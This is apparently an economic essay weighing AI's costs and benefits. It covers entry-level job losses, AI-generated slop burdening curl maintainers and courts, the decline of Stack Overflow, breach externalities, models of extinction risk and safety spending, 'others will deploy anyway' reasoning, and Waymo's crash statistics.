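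According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in the main white-collar sectors peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few employers can have replaced staff with ChatGPT that quickly, so something other than AI probably started the decline, even if AI has since prolonged it.

Comparisons between groups of workers are more informative. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings at entry level was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed across the wider economy. But some of those industries may also have hired too many people during the pandemic. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen partly addressed this problem in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025) by using payroll records to compare occupations within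 the same firms, so that a general hiring freeze at a firm could not explain the result. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed.

AI has therefore probably reduced hiring of some young workers, but nobody yet knows how many of the 1.5 million missing jobs it accounts for. Guy Berger, Burning Glass's director of economic research, told S&P Global (2025) that it was unclear how much AI's effect on entry-level jobs mattered in aggregate.

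Even a reliable count of jobs would not give the cost to society. A critic who multiplied 1.5 million jobs by a salary of $80,000 to get a loss of $120 billion a year would be blaming AI for the whole gap, assuming that everyone who missed out on an office job is now idle, and ignoring what the offices still produce. Axios reports that these sectors' output kept growing while their employment shrank.

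The loss of junior jobs can do lasting harm. A firm that trains a junior lawyer also benefits the firms that hire her later. If the firm gives the junior work to AI instead, it saves the whole cost of training her but bears only part of the harm from the later shortage of experienced lawyers.

Retraining and unemployment are also costs. In *Workforce in motion*, a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers may have to change occupation over the next decade because of automation and other trends. Only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. If the other 9.4 million each needed $10,000 of training, the total cost would be $94 billion. If each also spent six months out of work and would otherwise have produced $20,000 in that time, the total would be about $283 billion. How quickly people find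 new work can therefore affect the total more than the price of training does.

That speed depends partly on how customers respond to lower prices. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a job market in which AI systems compete with human applicants. In the simulation, AI adds 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when customers buy little more as prices fall, and near zero when they buy much more, although it does about a third of the work in both cases. Some workers may also gain. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), wages rise for people whose skills complement AI.

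### Do layoffs hurt other companies?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that layoffs also harm other firms, because people who lose their pay buy less. In their model, N identical firms belong to one industry and sell partly to its workers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. The industry loses some of the worker's spending:

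ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Here w is the wage, η is the share of lost income that the worker replaces through a new job or benefits, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. Suppose the wage is $100 and the AI costs $30, so the firm saves $70. With the economists' illustrative values of 0.5 for λ and 0.3 for η, the industry loses $35 of spending. If the industry has ten firms, the one that automates loses $3.50 of this spending and its rivals lose $31.50.

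Some tasks are harder to automate than others. If k measures how fast the difficulty rises as a firm automates more, each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, but the firms' combined profit is highest at a share of (s − ℓ)/k. With k at $100, these shares are 66.5 percent and 35 percent. Automation adds $1.16 of profit per original job at 66.5 percent and $6.13 at 35 percent. No firm will automate less on its own, because it would give up its own savings and still suffer from its rivals' layoffs.

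The effect disappears if displaced workers soon earn as much as before, and it reverses if they earn more. In a related model, *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) finds that quick re-employment nearby can remove the loss of demand, but that jobs in another region don't help local firms. Shops in the other region gain those customers, so much of the local loss is a transfer within the country.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also assume at first that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If owners instead spend half their profits there, the share that each firm automates falls only from 66.5 to about 64 percent.

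A more serious problem is that the lost sales are largely a transfer from firms to customers. The basic model holds output constant and lets the price fall until customers buy all of it, so when spending drops by $35, customers get the same goods for $35 less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the harm from excessive automation a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that is nobody else's gain, but they count only workers' income and owners' profits, not what customers save. They want to tax automation by the amount it costs rivals, $31.50 per task in the example, which would charge firms partly for making goods cheaper.

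They may still be right that firms automate too much, but for a different reason. In the example, the displaced worker replaces $30 of her $100 wage. If she earns that $30 in a new job, it reflects what her time now produces and only just covers the AI's $30 cost. The firm saves $70, but society saves nothing unless her extra free time has some value. The harm comes from her wasted working time, which the translator example already counts, not from the firms' lost sales.

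When prices are slow to fall, lower spending leads firms to cut production and lay off people whom AI has not replaced. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement is not yet large enough for their effect to be visible, and that they have identified a vulnerability rather than a current crisis. In February 2026, Axios described low unemployment and rapid growth, neither of which would be expected if demand had collapsed.

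### Checking other people's AI output

People who use AI to write quickly can create work for their readers. Suppose an employee saves 30 minutes by having AI draft a report, and three colleagues each spend 20 minutes working out what it means. The company loses half an hour overall, but a survey of only the writer would record a gain of half an hour.

In September 2025, researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford University published a survey of 1,150 American employees about "workslop", their word for AI-made work that looks finished but isn't useful. Forty percent said they had received some in the previous month and estimated that each case took almost two hours to deal with. BetterUp sells workplace coaching, and people may misjudge the time they lose to AI just as they misjudge the time they save.

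An employer pays for both the writer's time and the reader's, so it has a reason to fix the problem. Volunteers who maintain free software have less protection. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer tool built into a vast number of devices. In July 2025 he wrote that about 20 percent of that year's security reports to the project were AI slop, and that only about 5 percent of all reports identified a real flaw. Each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour. The team therefore received about four AI slop reports for every real flaw, and spent at least six person-hours on them. The project stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026.

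AI has also helped curl. In 2025 a researcher used AI tools to find problems that led to about 50 fixes, and Stenberg praised the results. The figures on slop come from a period of weaker models, so the proportion of false reports may have fallen since. But handling a large number of accurate reports also takes time, because somebody has to repair each flaw.

Researchers studying the costs of AI to courts and scientific journals have mostly counted documents rather than the hours people spend checking them. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 court cases involving AI-invented material by late 2025. Judges and opposing lawyers have to look up each false citation, and fining the lawyer responsible doesn't give them that time back. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, published in December 2025, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists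 who began using AI to write posted about a third more papers on one major preprint site, and over half more on two others. Editors therefore had more manuscripts to assess, and could no longer use polished prose as a quick sign of quality in these papers.

### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Faivre and Cen describe how creators whose work helps train AI can later lose income to it. If customers get equally good work for less, much of that loss is a transfer from creators to customers. Society as a whole loses if people stop producing new work that others would have used. Free public websites are a good place to look for this effect because their contributors are mostly unpaid and their readers are easy to count.

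Programmers answer one another's questions in public on Stack Overflow. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early versions were less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to these sites.

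This comparison controls for anything that affected all the sites equally, but not for problems specific to Stack Overflow, such as complaints about its strict moderators. Experienced users also posted less, and the quality of the remaining posts, as measured by readers' votes, changed little, so the lost posts were not only the bad ones. In a separate 2024 study, Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen found that visits to Stack Overflow had dropped by about 12 percent, while programming communities on Reddit showed no decline. They suggested that people stay on Reddit partly for the social contact.

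The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views over several months were about 8 percent lower than a year earlier. It blamed AI answers in search engines and a shift towards social video, but a year-on-year comparison can't separate the two. Neal Reeves, Wenjie Yin and Elena Simperl compared language editions according to whether ChatGPT was available to their readers. They found that page views grew less where it was available, but found little evidence of an effect on editing. Readers may be leaving before contributors do, but Wikipedia recruits its editors from its readers.

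AI companies also directly raise Wikipedia's costs when their software copies the site, and donors pay for the additional capacity. The Wikimedia Foundation said in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs.

A drop in visits to Stack Overflow is not in itself a loss to society. A programmer who gets a good answer from a chatbot in one minute instead of ten saves nine minutes, and the site's lost advertising revenue is mainly a transfer. But the chatbot's private answer helps only her, whereas a public answer that saved 200 later readers ten minutes each would save them about 33 hours in total.

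Those readers can now ask a chatbot too, so most of the 33 hours is lost only where chatbots answer badly. Bad answers are most likely on new software and rare faults, because models have little material about them to learn from. Fewer public answers today could make future models worse at these questions. AI companies can partly replace the missing material by running code to see whether it works, or by training on their users' conversations. The second method keeps the knowledge in a company's private data instead of a public archive, so competitors and people who don't use AI can't read it.

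### Security breaches that harm outsiders

A company that connects AI to its files and systems can put its customers at risk. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, d. Its profit is

π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − pL − d

where p = α/(α + d) and L = λαθ

The AI's capability is θ, and μ measures how well the firm has prepared to use it. The cost of reorganising work is α²/2. The probability of a breach, p, rises with deployment and falls with security spending. The firm loses L if a breach happens, and λ measures how severe breaches are in its industry.

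If outsiders lose e for every 1 that the firm loses, society's objective is

W = π − epL

For financial services, Choi sets θ and μ at 2, λ at 1.25 and e at 1, so that outsiders lose as much as the firm does. These values give the following results, in the model's units rather than dollars.

| Who decides | Deployment | Security spending | Firm's profit | Outsiders' expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
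| The firm | 1.84 | 1.07 | 1.69 | 2.91 | −1.22 |
| A regulator that controls only deployment | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| A planner that controls deployment and security | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

The firm earns a profit while making society worse off. A regulator that can only limit deployment has to cut it drastically, because the firm will still spend too little on security. A planner that controls both deployment and security spending would allow twice as much deployment as the regulator, with more than twice as much security spending per unit.

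Choi presents these numbers as illustrations, not estimates. He scaled λ from IBM's figures on the average cost of a breach, but nobody has measured how much AI-related breaches cost outsiders. The model also assumes that firms give more capable AI wider access to their systems. Choi cites a survey which found that 74 percent of organisations give AI agents more access than they need, but this supports the assumption only indirectly. A firm that restricts access to what each task requires can avoid much of the harm while still using the AI.

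Some breach losses can be counted as transfers. A ransom moves money from the victim to a criminal, so the loss cancels out only if the analysis counts the criminal's gain as a benefit. The cost of repairs and interrupted services is a net loss either way.

Choi's measure of social welfare is itself one-sided, since it subtracts outsiders' losses but omits their gains. If each unit of deployment also brings outsiders a benefit b, the firm's own choice does more good than harm once b exceeds about 0.66. When b exceeds 1.58, the firm deploys too little, because the gains it ignores are larger than the losses.

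AI could benefit the public by improving computer security. Suppose it finds a flaw in software that 10,000 companies share, and the repair cuts each company's chance of a breach by 1 in 1,000. The repair would prevent 10 breaches on average, saving $48.8 million at IBM's 2024 average cost of $4.88 million per breach. Defenders have already used Claude to find many flaws, which suggests that the total savings could be large. But attackers can also use AI to find flaws, which is why Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. In November 2025, the company disclosed that hackers had used its coding agent to automate major stages of an espionage campaign.

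Like emissions savings, these gains count only in favour of the uses of AI that produce them. If criminals steal customers' files through a bank's email agent, the bank can't offset the losses by citing flaws that security researchers found with a different tool.

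## Catastrophic risk as a cost to people who did not choose it

A security breach can harm a company's customers, but an AI catastrophe could kill people who have no connection with the company at all. Such a loss enters the account like any other uncertain one, weighted by its probability. Suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the United States, about 330 million people. The expected number of deaths is 3.3 million. At $10 million per statistical life, a round figure below the Department of Transportation's, the expected loss is

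0.01 × 330 million × $10 million = $33 trillion

The 1 percent is an assumption about AI as a whole, not an estimate for any one model. A smaller chance would reduce the expected loss proportionally.

| Chance that everyone in the country dies | Expected deaths | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.3 million | $33 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33,000 | $330 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 330 | $3.3 billion |

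Someone could call any of these chances "low", but the $172 billion a year that American users are estimated to gain from AI is a tiny fraction of the first loss, about half the second and more than fifty times the third. One year of that gain equals the expected loss at a chance of about 1 in 19,000. Anthropic's ratings of "low" and "very low" are therefore of little use for comparing the gain with the expected loss without at least a rough probability.

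### Where the valuation breaks down

The value of a statistical life applies only to small risks, such as the 1 in 100,000 in EPA's example, and a 1 percent risk is a thousand times larger. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk would be worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person of about $85,000. For certain death, the same method gives $10 million per person, or about 118 years of national output for the whole population, which is more than people could pay. The amount they would demand to accept the risk might have no limit, so the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept is widest here.

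The calculation also treats a 1 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to 3.3 million deaths in separate accidents, because the expected number of deaths is the same. But after the accidents, the other 99 percent of people would survive, along with their families, institutions and future children, while if everyone died, nobody would be left to recover. The $33 trillion also excludes everyone outside the United States and everyone not yet born. It is a rough figure, good enough to show that a 1 percent risk would be an enormous cost, but not to settle a close case.

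### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Economists have tried to avoid some of these problems by modelling the choice directly. In a model by Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by 10 percent for every year that society uses it, but each year also carries a chance of human extinction. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk > value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption

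Jones puts the right-hand side at about 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the left-hand side is 10 and society should go ahead, but at 2 percent it falls to 5 and society should stop at once.

As people grow richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, so even in the first case society should eventually stop using the AI. When it should stop depends on γ, Jones's measure of how fast the value of extra consumption falls. When consumption rises by 1 percent, the value of one more dollar falls by about γ percent. If γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent total risk of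 extinction.

In a second version, society faces the extinction risk only once, when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle column, where γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1 percent risk because wellbeing has a ceiling. On a scale where death is 0 and an average American's life today is 6, infinite consumption reaches only 7. Moving from 6 to 7 justifies at most a one-in-seven chance of losing everything, or 14 percent. Ordinary growth would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent.

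Jones adds up the welfare of everyone, including people born later, though he gives later years less weight. But everyone in the model has the same income, shares equally in the growth and faces the same danger, so nobody bears the risk without sharing the gains. A person who receives none of the gains has no reason to accept any of the risk, whatever γ is. Jones notes that poor people might rationally gamble more than rich people because extra consumption is worth more to them, but this holds only if the extra consumption reaches them. He also concedes that many people see a 10 percent chance of extinction as worse than the death of 10 percent of the population, and that taking this view into account would lower the acceptable risks.

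### Longer lives for people now alive

The last column of the table has much higher figures because longer life doesn't lose its value as quickly as extra consumption does. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds his case on this point. He supposes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If launching it carries a chance x of killing everyone, the launch increases life expectancy when

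(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a full account has to include the deaths that AI might prevent. A long delay can mean certain death for someone seriously ill.

He also considers waiting while researchers make AI safer. In his simplest model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

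(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1 in 40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400) and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the answer is about 19 percent. Starting from a 50 percent risk, society would wait about nine years and then accept nearly a one-in-five chance of extinction. In richer models, Bostrom often finds it best to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers could learn most from studying the actual system.

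Bostrom considers the average interests of people now alive and deliberately leaves out future generations. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He recognises that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

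A weakness of the surgery comparison is that patients consent to operations, while bystanders do not consent to an AI launch. Averaging hides this difference. A launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each would pass the averaging test, since 0.03 × 1,400 is 42 years. It would even pass the Kaldor-Hicks test if the survivors gained enough, though nobody could compensate the dead.

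Bostrom shows that a fairly high risk can be in the interest of people now alive, provided that the technology delivers the promised medicine. A developer can't use his 97 percent figure to defend a coding assistant or a chatbot. To apply his argument to a particular model, the developer would have to show how much sooner that model brings the life-extending treatments and how much risk it adds.

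### Paying to reduce the risk

Society can also spend money on making AI safer. The benefit of a safety measure is the risk it removes, so a huge expected loss doesn't justify spending on measures that barely reduce it.

In his March 2025 draft, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years and that spending on safety could remove at most half of it. He also assumes that spending one year's national output would remove half of that removable part. He calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, which would cut the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent, but in a third of them it is zero because the risk is very small or the spending does little good.

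Jones reaches these results without counting future generations. Adding one future generation as large as the present population raises the 15.8 percent to 29.5 percent.

However, the 15.8 percent looks much too high for the assumptions behind it. With output of $85,000 per person, it comes to about $134,000 each over ten years, but cutting the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent is worth only about $33,000 each, at $10 million per life. The draft's equation seems to treat ten years of spending as if it reduced people's consumption for only one year. With all ten years counted, even the first dollar spent would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The simulations use the same equation, so their average is probably also too high.

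Cheaper safety measures could still be well worth the money. If a $10 billion research programme cut the risk to Americans from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, the reduction would be worth $330 billion. The case for safety spending therefore depends heavily on how much each additional dollar reduces the risk, a figure Jones had to assume.

### Waiting when damage is irreversible

Many possible disasters would leave survivors who might still be able to stop using AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. In their main example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. When it arrives, half the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the damage in each is one to five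 times what the sector produces.

Waiting is valuable because it lets people learn about the risk. If 20 years pass without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent. Society should therefore start with the least dangerous sectors and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. Adoption should be slower in the second case because the potential damage grows with the technology's capabilities. When potential damage is small compared with output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

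These dates depend on illustrative numbers and the assumption that people learn at the same rate however widely they use AI. If limited use reveals dangers that nobody could find in a laboratory, some early adoption is worth more than the model implies. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

Unlike Jones and Bostrom, they distinguish the damage to society from the part that the adopting firm bears. A firm that bears only part of the damage adopts too early. They would correct this with a tax on use before any disaster:

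tax = yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × (social damage − firm's own damage) ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

Social damage and the firm's own damage are measured per year, as multiples of output. If a disaster in a sector would do damage of four times output and the firm would bear half of it, the initial tax with the slower-growing technology is 0.01 × 0.5 × 2 ÷ 0.014, or about 71 percent of output. After 20 years without a disaster, the tax falls to about 30 percent. To set such a tax, regulators need some idea of the damage in each sector. If regulators can't tax sectors separately, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest temporarily barring the technology from the most dangerous ones.

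### Why companies do not pay for the risk in advance

In principle, the threat of lawsuits could make firms take account of harm to outsiders. This works reasonably well for accidents whose damages a company can afford to pay. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $20 billion of damage, and the victims can prove it, its owners lose $20 billion and have good reason to prevent the next accident.

The threat fails when the damage exceeds everything the company owns. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose their investment but not their other property. A 1 percent chance of losing a $1 trillion company costs its owners $10 billion in expectation, about one-3,300th of the expected loss of life in the opening example, which is valued at $33 trillion. A court also can't collect damages if the catastrophe kills the victims and destroys the legal system.

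Insurance would not cover the full cost of a catastrophe. An insurer can cover house fires because only a few of its customers' houses burn each year, and everyone's premiums pay for those claims. A catastrophe would produce more claims at once than the insurer could pay, which is why ordinary home policies exclude war and nuclear accidents. An insurer might still cover a developer for up to $1 billion, but the premium would reflect only the first $1 billion of damage.

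Executives and shareholders would die in a global catastrophe too, so they have some reason for caution. But at the official figure of $10 million per life, a 1 percent risk of death costs an executive $100,000. If the project is expected to add $1 billion to the value of her shares, she gains financially even if she values her life at a hundred times that figure. She therefore has a personal reason to go ahead, whether or not she believes rivals would proceed anyway. Other people's deaths affect her decision only as far as she cares about them or a regulator makes her pay for them. One advantage of a tax on use is that the government collects it while the company can still pay.

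### When the worst case dominates the sum

The $33 trillion calculation includes one possible disaster with a known probability. In reality there are many, and nobody has enough experience of the worst ones to know how likely they are. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this ignorance produces "fat tails", meaning that the probability of extreme losses shrinks slowly as the losses grow. The most extreme losses can then matter more than everything else in the account.

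In both examples below, each loss is ten times larger than the previous one, but it is a tenth as likely in the first example and a hundredth as likely in the second.

| Size of loss | Chance, first case | Adds to expected loss | Chance, second case | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100 | $10 billion | 1 in 100 | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion |
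| $100 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | 1 in 1 million | $0.1 billion |

The second total levels off near $11.1 billion as an analyst adds rows, while the first grows by $10 billion with each one and so depends on how many she includes. Few people could tell from experience which case a once-in-history disaster belongs to.

Weitzman measured harm in welfare instead of dollars. In his model the expected harm is unlimited, because welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. To get a finite answer, he had to put a value on the loss of civilisation, and the result depends critically on that value. Cost-benefit analysis of AI has the same problem, since the official value of a life is of little help in estimating what the survival of humanity is worth.

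Nordhaus (2010) replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that taking unlimited harm literally would justify almost any precaution. Suppose deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumptions, society should pay even if the chance of impact is 1 in 100 billion billion. If the loss is instead valued at a finite $3.3 quadrillion, or $10 million for each American, paying is justified only if the chance exceeds about 0.3 percent.

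Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail makes the expected harm infinite only if the tail is fat enough and aversion to risk is strong enough. He still thought that extreme events are sometimes of the greatest importance. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. The two positions are compatible if we drop the claim of infinite harm.

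Dropping the assumption of unlimited losses also removes a problem for anyone who wants to use the argument against AI. Refusing AI could carry a risk of catastrophe too, if AI would have helped to stop a pandemic or a war. If the possible losses are unlimited on both sides, the calculation gives no answer.

Nordhaus gives a more useful test, using the example of rules on how close to an earthquake fault people can build. An analyst first plans for earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance each year, then includes those with a 0.1 percent chance, then 0.01 percent, and checks whether the recommended distance from the fault keeps changing. A developer could do the same with AI disasters. If counting a catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance turns a deployment's net benefit into a net harm, and the evidence can't rule out a risk of that size, the developer has not shown a net benefit.

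## What deployment is compared with

Any claim about the benefits or harms of a deployment depends on a baseline, which often goes unstated. A developer who says that rivals would release anyway compares its release with a world in which they do. Someone who says that delay leads to deaths compares deployment with a world without the product. Someone who demands proof of safety first makes the same comparison, but assumes that the product's absence harms nobody.

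### "Others will deploy anyway"

This argument has three premises: rivals will release an equivalent system whatever this developer does, the harm will be the same whether or not this developer releases its own, and a developer is responsible only for the difference it makes.

Anthropic has a formal procedure for arguments of this kind, called marginal risk analysis. Marginal risk is the risk that one developer adds to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise, reasoning that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

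When industry-wide risk is high, Anthropic can rely on this argument only with a benefits analysis and, if the argument plays a major role, approval from its board and trustees. It must also disclose how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its risk assessment, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge significant risks even when its share of them is small.

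These precautions are sensible because every developer can use the argument to excuse itself at the same time. Suppose 100 units of harm occur if at least one of ten developers releases a system. If all ten release, each can truthfully say that the harm would have happened even if it had not released, so each adds zero harm by this measure although together they cause 100 units.

The zero depends on what the others do. If each of the other nine releases independently with probability p, one developer's release adds

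100 × (1 − p)⁹

If a developer holds back a model and each of nine rivals independently has a 50 percent chance of releasing a similar one, the chance that none does is only 0.2 percent. If each rival has a 20 percent chance, it is 13 percent. With a single rival that is as likely as not to release, it is 50 percent. The chance is higher still if the developer's own release would push rivals to follow.

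Many harms also don't work like this. Each new data centre adds pollution, however many others exist. Criminals can choose which model to use, so the least protected model adds a great deal to the danger of misuse, while a well-protected one may add almost nothing.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made him worse off, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The group that does the harm is the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. In the developer example, that group is all ten developers.

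A developer can reply that it controls only its own action. If the other nine will release anyway, holding back protects nobody and gives up whatever good the developer could have done. This is a fair point about a single company's choice, but it doesn't entitle the company to tell the public that the technology is harmless. A regulator with power over all ten can prevent the whole 100, so it should use a different baseline. A developer that sincerely believes it can't stop the harm alone has a strong reason to support such a regulator.

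### Using the same baseline for benefits

If rivals would cause the harm anyway, they would usually supply most of the benefit too. For example, if ten systems together give their users 60 units of benefit, the last one might add only 2 of those units because it is nearly the same as the others.

| Baseline | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody releases | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| The other nine release | 2 | 0 | 2 |
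| Nobody releases (for benefit), the other nine release (for harm) | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The −40 is useful to a government deciding whether to allow the technology, and the 2 is useful to a developer deciding whether to join in. The 60 isn't useful to anyone, because it mixes two baselines. An account that sets marginal risk against total benefit is one-sided, even if both figures are correct.

The marginal benefit of a new chatbot may well be small, since the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests that many users would switch to a rival. Anthropic's policy doesn't require its benefits analysis to use the same baseline as its risk analysis, although the company tried in February to count only its differential impact.

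A careful developer has a better argument that deployment serves the public if its customers would otherwise use a rival's less safe system. Its release then reduces harm, and the accounting should include that reduction. But the developer has to show that its safeguards are better and that it mostly takes customers from rivals instead of attracting people who would otherwise not use such a system.

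### "Delay costs lives"

Driverless cars are the best-documented case for this argument. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the research organisation RAND, modelled American road deaths in 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
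| Time until driverless cars cover 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting therefore costs 520,000 lives in this comparison, and in none of the 500 futures did it save more lives in the long run.

Very little of the gain comes from the first cars. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars had covered 1 percent of the miles that year and been 10 percent safer than human drivers, they would have saved about 37 lives. Early release saves so many more lives because the cars improve with experience and people have 20 more years to adopt them. The head start in adoption probably matters more, because the early cars become about 90 percent safer by 2035, only five years before nearly perfect cars go on sale in the other scenario.

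The benefits of early release also depend on the public continuing to accept the cars. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. This has already happened to individual companies. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, note that Uber and Cruise shut down their programmes after one car killed a pedestrian and another dragged one. (RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded a driverless vehicle company, and says that he had no influence on the study.)

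### What Waymo's 82 percent covers

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 percent less common, so people who never chose to ride in a Waymo appear to benefit too.

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same areas, including people who are drunk or distracted. Waymo gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most, and raises the human figure to account for injury crashes not reported to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74 percent. The comparison leaves out freeways, and Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to test for a difference in deaths alone.

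Other methods support the main finding. In a study funded by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh and colleagues read crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to police. They found that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than the human rate, though they had only 64 Waymo crashes to study. They caution that beating the average human driver doesn't make a car "safe", because the average includes impaired and aggressive drivers.

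A larger gap in the 82 percent figure is that it compares a Waymo mile with a human-driven mile, though one does not always replace the other. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, found that Waymo's cars in California had a passenger on board for only about 54 percent of their miles between August 2023 and December 2025. If r is the number of human-driven miles that each Waymo mile replaces, then

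injury crashes avoided per million Waymo miles = 3.77r − 0.67

| What Waymo replaces | r | Injury crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| One human-driven mile for every Waymo mile | 1 | 3.10 |
| A private car trip for every passenger trip | 0.54 | 1.37 |
| A private car trip for half of passenger trips | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| No human driving | 0 | −0.67 |

The top row is close to the truth if riders would otherwise have taken an Uber or Lyft, since Abdelhalim cites an estimate that those cars also drive more than 40 percent of their miles without a paying passenger. The third row is pessimistic but not absurd. 48 Hills (2024) describes a Californian study in which more than half of ordinary ride-hailing trips replaced public transport, walking, cycling or carpooling, or added new driving. Nobody has established the equivalent figure for robotaxis. Waymo (2024) reported that 36 percent of its San Francisco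 riders had used the service to connect to public transport, but that doesn't show how many of its trips replaced bus or train trips.

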